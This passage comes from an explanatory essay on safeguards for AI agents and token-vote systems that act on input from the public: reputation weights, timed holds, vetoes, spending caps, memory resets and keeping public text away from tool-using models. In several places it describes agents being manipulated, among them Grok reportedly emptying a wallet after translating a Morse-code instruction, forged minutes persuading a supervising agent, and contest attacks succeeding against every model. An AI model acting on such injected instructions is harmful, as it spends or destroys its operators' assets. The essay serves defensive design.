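An account can also earn trust and then misuse it. If its weight is the share of its past inputs that were good, an account with 200 good inputs can make ten hostile ones and still have a weight of 0.95. The operator could make recent inputs count for more, for example by multiplying the weight by 0.95 after each input and adding 0.05 if the input was good. Ten hostile inputs would then reduce a weight of 1 to 0.60. But ten good inputs would raise a new account from 0 to 0.40, so attackers could also gain trust quickly.

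Neither method reduces the weight of an account's first hostile input, because the account still has a good record at that point. Reputation therefore works best when an attacker has to misbehave many times to do serious harm. It offers little protection if one input from a trusted account can make an agent send money or delete a file.

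## Delayed execution, vetoes and limits on what the agent may do

A good record doesn't stop a trusted account's first hostile input, so some defences apply after the crowd has made its choice. Delayed execution means holding a chosen action for a set time so that someone can check or cancel it. Suppose customers talk a shop agent into making everything free at 2:00 p.m. With a ten-minute hold, the change would go through these steps:

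1. The agent chooses the new prices.
2. Software announces them to the staff, with the time at which they will take effect.
3. The old prices stay in force while the staff look at the change.
4. Any authorised person can cancel it before 2:10.
5. If nobody does, the software changes the prices.

A voting window comes before the execution delay. It collects the inputs that determine the choice, so nobody can be sure what the agent will do until it closes. Compound, a blockchain lending service, uses both a voting window and a delay. Holders of its tokens have two days to review a proposal and three days to vote on it. A proposal that passes enters a queue called a timelock, where it must be public for at least two days before the software can make the change (OpenZeppelin, 2019).

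Network lag occurs after an action and hides its result, so the Pokémon players were steering by an outdated picture of the game. Holding an action before it runs causes the same problem if each choice depends on the result of the last one. A hold therefore suits separate decisions, such as a purchase, much better than moving a character through a maze.

### How long to hold an action

Suppose the time until someone notices a bad action follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* minutes. This means that the chance of someone noticing in the next minute stays the same however long the action has been waiting. A hold of *h* minutes then catches a share

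1 − e^(−*h*/*m*)

of bad actions. If the mean is 5 minutes, a 10-minute hold catches 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. A 5-minute hold catches 63%, and it takes 23 minutes to catch 99%.

The 10-minute hold also delays honest participants. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 1% are hostile, the hold stops between eight and nine of the ten hostile actions. The 990 honest actions wait a total of 165 hours, or about 19 hours for each hostile action stopped.

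Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. Let *p* be the share of actions that are hostile, *H* the harm one of them does, and *c* the cost of delaying an action by a minute. The expected cost per action is

*c* × *h* + *p* × *H* × e^(−*h*/*m*).

The first term rises with the length of the hold and the second falls. The total is lowest when

*h* = *m* × ln(*pH*/(*cm*)),

or at no hold at all if *pH* is less than *cm*. With *m* at 5 minutes, *p* at 1% and *c* at one cent, an action that could do less than $5 of harm should go ahead at once. One that could do $50 of harm should wait about 12 minutes, and one that could do $5,000 of harm about 35.

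The formula assumes that somebody eventually notices every bad action. If one bad action in ten would never be noticed, those actions get through however long the hold is. For the $5,000 action, they cost an average of $5 per action taken, including honest ones. If approval is required, the action doesn't happen unless somebody looks at it. An approval that took a dollar's worth of someone's time and stopped only half of those unnoticed bad actions would save more than it cost.

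This suggests a rule with three tiers:

- The agent carries out cheaply reversible actions at once, such as changing the colour of a web page.
- Software holds actions that would be costly to reverse, such as a large order that the shop can cancel only for a fee.
- A named person approves irreversible actions, such as sending cryptocurrency or deleting the only copy of a file.

Attackers can also act when no staff are working. If staff arrive at nine, a 10-minute hold that starts at midnight ends before anyone can review the action, so the software should count only the minutes when someone is on duty.

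### Beanstalk

In April 2022 an attacker took about $77 million from Beanstalk, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) whose waiting period was in the wrong place. The case is relevant because Beanstalk counted votes and carried out the result automatically, like a bot that counts commands and acts on the result, although it involved a single attacker rather than a crowd, and no AI agent.

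Beanstalk issued a currency meant to stay worth a dollar and gave votes to people who deposited money. Proposals usually had to wait seven days, according to LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*. An emergency route shortened the wait to one day if a proposal had two-thirds of the votes.

The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to themselves, and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. A day later they took out a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same blockchain transaction. According to gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis*, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion this way, deposited it to gain votes, used the emergency route to carry out the proposal, and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts the attacker's share of the votes at 80%.

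Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the developers, puts users' stolen assets at $77 million. Some accounts put the loss at about $182 million because they include Beanstalk's own currency, which the developers destroyed before the attacker could use it. Fortune (2022) reported that the developers offered to let the attacker keep 10% if they returned the rest. The developers later replaced the voting program with a multisig wallet, which moves money only when several people sign.

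People had a day to read the malicious proposal but no time to respond to the vote, because the attacker's majority appeared and took effect in the same transaction. gmhacker.eth blames the lack of a delay between the vote and its execution, while *Balancing Security and Liquidity* blames the lack of a delay between acquiring tokens and voting with them. Either delay would have defeated a flash loan. An attacker with $1 billion of their own could have waited out both, so someone would have had to cancel the proposal to stop them.

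An operator whose agent takes votes from the public could count only accounts that joined before the vote was announced, which would exclude accounts bought for that vote, and then wait before letting the agent act on the result.

### Delays that left time to respond

Maker, another lending service, added a delay before anyone attacked it. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) reports that researchers warned Maker on 7 February 2020 that an attacker could take over its voting system, and on 18 February that flash loans made this easier. Three days later Maker switched on a 24-hour delay.

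At Compound, a delay after a vote gave the losing side time to bargain. In July 2024 a large token holder known as Humpy won a vote, with nearly 52% in favour, to move about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a fund linked to him. Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* reports that Compound's head of business development offered to share 30% of the service's reserves with token holders if Humpy cancelled the proposal, and threatened to remove his voting power if he didn't. Humpy cancelled it. Compound's team called the proposal a risk to the service, but Humpy had won under its rules. The delay let each side put pressure on the other but didn't settle who was right.

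A long voting window can serve the same purpose if the attacker has to reveal the attack early. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on organisations run by token votes, describes two attempts to take over Indexed Finance in November 2023. A founder's public appeal brought out just enough votes to defeat the first. The second attacker bought more tokens, but the community had already proposed locking the money away forever, and voting on that proposal would end before voting on the attacker's, so the attacker settled for about $10,000.

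Delays also hold up repairs. In 2021 a faulty update made Compound pay some users far too much. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes Compound's founder as saying that there was no way to switch the payments off. Any fix would take at least seven days, according to Blockworks. Tally, which makes software for governance votes, mentioned a fast track with a shorter delay and a higher voting threshold as a possible remedy. Beanstalk's emergency route was this kind of fast track, and it could spend money. An emergency power that could only pause the system would be safer.

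Pausing a system to limit an attack can also disrupt its other users. In September 2026 someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens and took control of two applications that held $9.5 million on Neutron, a blockchain that was being wound down. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, reports that operators limited the loss by pausing Neutron and then Cosmos Hub, a connected network. Everyone else who used Cosmos Hub had to wait about 24 hours.

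### Wikipedia's held edits

Wikipedia provides the best measurements of how holding contributions for review affects a large, open crowd. Some editions use Flagged Revisions, software that shows readers the last approved version of a page until a trusted user approves new edits by untrusted users. Untrusted users are typically people with no account, a new account or few edits. English Wikipedia uses a version called pending changes on selected pages. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), 25 language editions have adopted the software, and each can set its own rules for who needs review and who may review.

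Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared activity on 17 of these editions before and after the change. As a rough measure of bad edits, they counted edits that readers could see and that other editors later reversed. The monthly number fell by 1.78 standard deviations for people without accounts and by 1.27 for all editors, which are large falls compared with how much the number usually varies. It didn't clearly change for established editors, whose work didn't need review.

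The side effects were smaller. Edits by people without accounts fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, though Tran and colleagues treat this result as tentative. They found no clear fall in edits by first-time editors with accounts, but newcomers were slightly less likely to return. The quality of edits did not measurably improve, so the system apparently hid bad edits without leading people to make better ones. The study could easily have missed side effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

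These results are encouraging for an agent that maintains a document or a web page, because the public can keep using the old version while a change waits. They are less relevant to a bot in a live conversation, which has no old version of a reply to show. Wikipedia also has unusually many willing reviewers. On the German edition, tens of thousands of volunteers handle nearly all held edits within 24 hours. Other editions have struggled to find enough reviewers, and in 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped accepting requests to install the software.

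### When nobody is watching

Delaying a proposal's execution helps only if someone reviews it in the meantime. The attacker who targeted Synthetify, a dormant financial service, in October 2023 first submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. Each was open for seven days, and only the attacker voted. Having learned that nobody was paying attention, the attacker hid a theft in another proposal and passed it unopposed.

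BonkDAO, which manages the treasury of a joke cryptocurrency, lost about $20 million in July 2026, according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). Unlock Blockchain reports that the attacker submitted the proposal on 30 June, then spent a few days acquiring enough tokens to reach the threshold of 1% of the supply. The transfer was visible from the start and went through as soon as the vote closed on 6 July. QuillAudits, a company that sells security reviews, recommends a hold of 24 to 72 hours after such votes. But people had already had six days to notice the transfer, so a hold would have helped only if the result of the vote had attracted more attention than the proposal.

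Automatic alerts can make this more likely. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) says that its customer Reserve caught a nearly identical proposal some months earlier and voted it down within 24 hours. Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* reports that in August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance spotted a suspicious proposal targeting a $1.2 million treasury less than 48 hours before it could take effect. Both reports rely on accounts from the companies that raised the alarm.

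### Tired reviewers and hostile vetoes

Reviewers can also have too much to read. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute. If checking one took ten seconds, Microsoft would have needed 17 people reading without a break to keep up. Attackers can also create a backlog on purpose. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how someone could submit a proposal, wait for opponents to vote, cancel it and submit it again from another account. Each round takes up the opponents' time and makes them pay a transaction fee.

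A second language model could read everything, but people can persuade it too, just as they used forged minutes to persuade the supervising agent at The Wall Street Journal. Human reviewers are better used on the few actions in the top tier, which they have time to check individually.

People who can cancel an agent's actions can use that power to steer it. Suppose 1,000 people are watching an agent, any one of them can cancel an action, and each has a 0.1% chance of cancelling a given action for fun. If they act independently, they will cancel about 63% of the agent's actions. Requiring five cancellations reduces this to about 0.4%, but someone who wants to disrupt the agent can meet that threshold alone with five accounts bought for 50 cents.

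Giving the veto to a few trusted people avoids this but gives them control over what the crowd can do. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that decisions may then pass only if the veto holders tolerate them. They also describe a milder veto, which prolongs a vote instead of ending it, and suggest making vetoes expensive to use. An operator could similarly let any participant flag an action, extend the hold once if there are enough flags, and let only staff cancel the action.

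Any check on harmful speech has to come before publication because, as Tran and colleagues point out, when moderators act afterwards the damage is always visible, even if only briefly. An agent's public replies should therefore be treated as irreversible actions, even though a post can be deleted. Having a person approve every reply would make most chatbots pointless. An operator could instead publish routine replies at once and hold for approval any that accuse a named person or alter a photograph of someone.

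### Lists, caps and clean memory

Limits on what the agent can do work even when nobody is awake to veto its actions. The simplest limit is a fixed list of permitted actions, enforced by ordinary software. If a shop's software rejected any price below cost, customers could still talk the agent into announcing free snacks, but the price on the touchscreen would not change.

A spending cap limits the loss from actions on the list. It has to cover a period as well as each purchase, because a crowd that can't get one $8,000 order approved may get a hundred $80 orders approved instead. If an agent can spend $200 a day and someone checks its accounts every three days, the operator can lose at most $600 before anyone looks. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest a similar cap on how much of a treasury one proposal can spend. They also cite a design by Eyal and Sirer in which software holds outgoing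 payments for, say, 24 hours and automatically reverses them if money is leaving too fast. The rules for automatic reversal are hard to get right because a day of heavy but legitimate spending can look like theft.

Such limits help only if someone turns them on. CryptoSlate reports that after the theft from Grok's wallet, Bankr's developer pointed to controls that account owners could already use, including a switch to stop Bankr from acting on replies on X. But Bankr creates wallets automatically, so an owner may not know these controls exist. Blocking payments until the owner allows them would be safer.

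Resetting an agent's memory limits how long a successful attack lasts. If the software restores a clean copy of the agent's notes every night, an instruction that someone planted on Monday is gone by Tuesday. The copy shouldn't be a summary written by the agent, because that could carry the instruction over. Resetting also deletes useful warnings. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, a lack of such warnings helped an impostor. The operator should therefore keep lists of owners and blocked accounts in separate software that a reset doesn't affect.

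### Keeping public text away from tools

An operator can also keep text from the public away from the part of the agent that can act, because filtering out suspicious messages is not enough. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, argued that even a filter that worked 99% of the time would only delay attackers, and that operators would have to retest their defences with every new model. The message that emptied Grok's wallet was reportedly in Morse code, which Grok translated. A filter that checked for payment orders in English would have missed it.

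One stricter design uses two models. The first reads the public's messages but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with fixed options, such as a product and a quantity. Software checks the form and passes it to the second model, which has tools but never sees the messages. In another design, the agent plans its steps from the operator's request before it reads anything from outside. Public text can supply details for those steps but can't add new steps, and software blocks it from supplying sensitive details such as the recipient of a payment.

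The contests of 2025 and 2026 support putting the final check outside the model. Attackers got past every model in the 2025 Gray Swan contest, while the separate program at the top level of Uchibeke's simulated bank let no payment through. The contests used different tasks, but a program that compares a recipient with a list returns the same result however persuasive the message is.

Limiting an agent to fixed options makes it less flexible. A support agent that can't act on what customers write can't give a refund for an unusual reason, and someone has to foresee every option on the form. The crowd can still choose badly among the permitted options. If AI Village's T-shirt shop had offered a fixed list of designs that included a bear, the spectators' fake market news could still have led Gemini to choose the bear.
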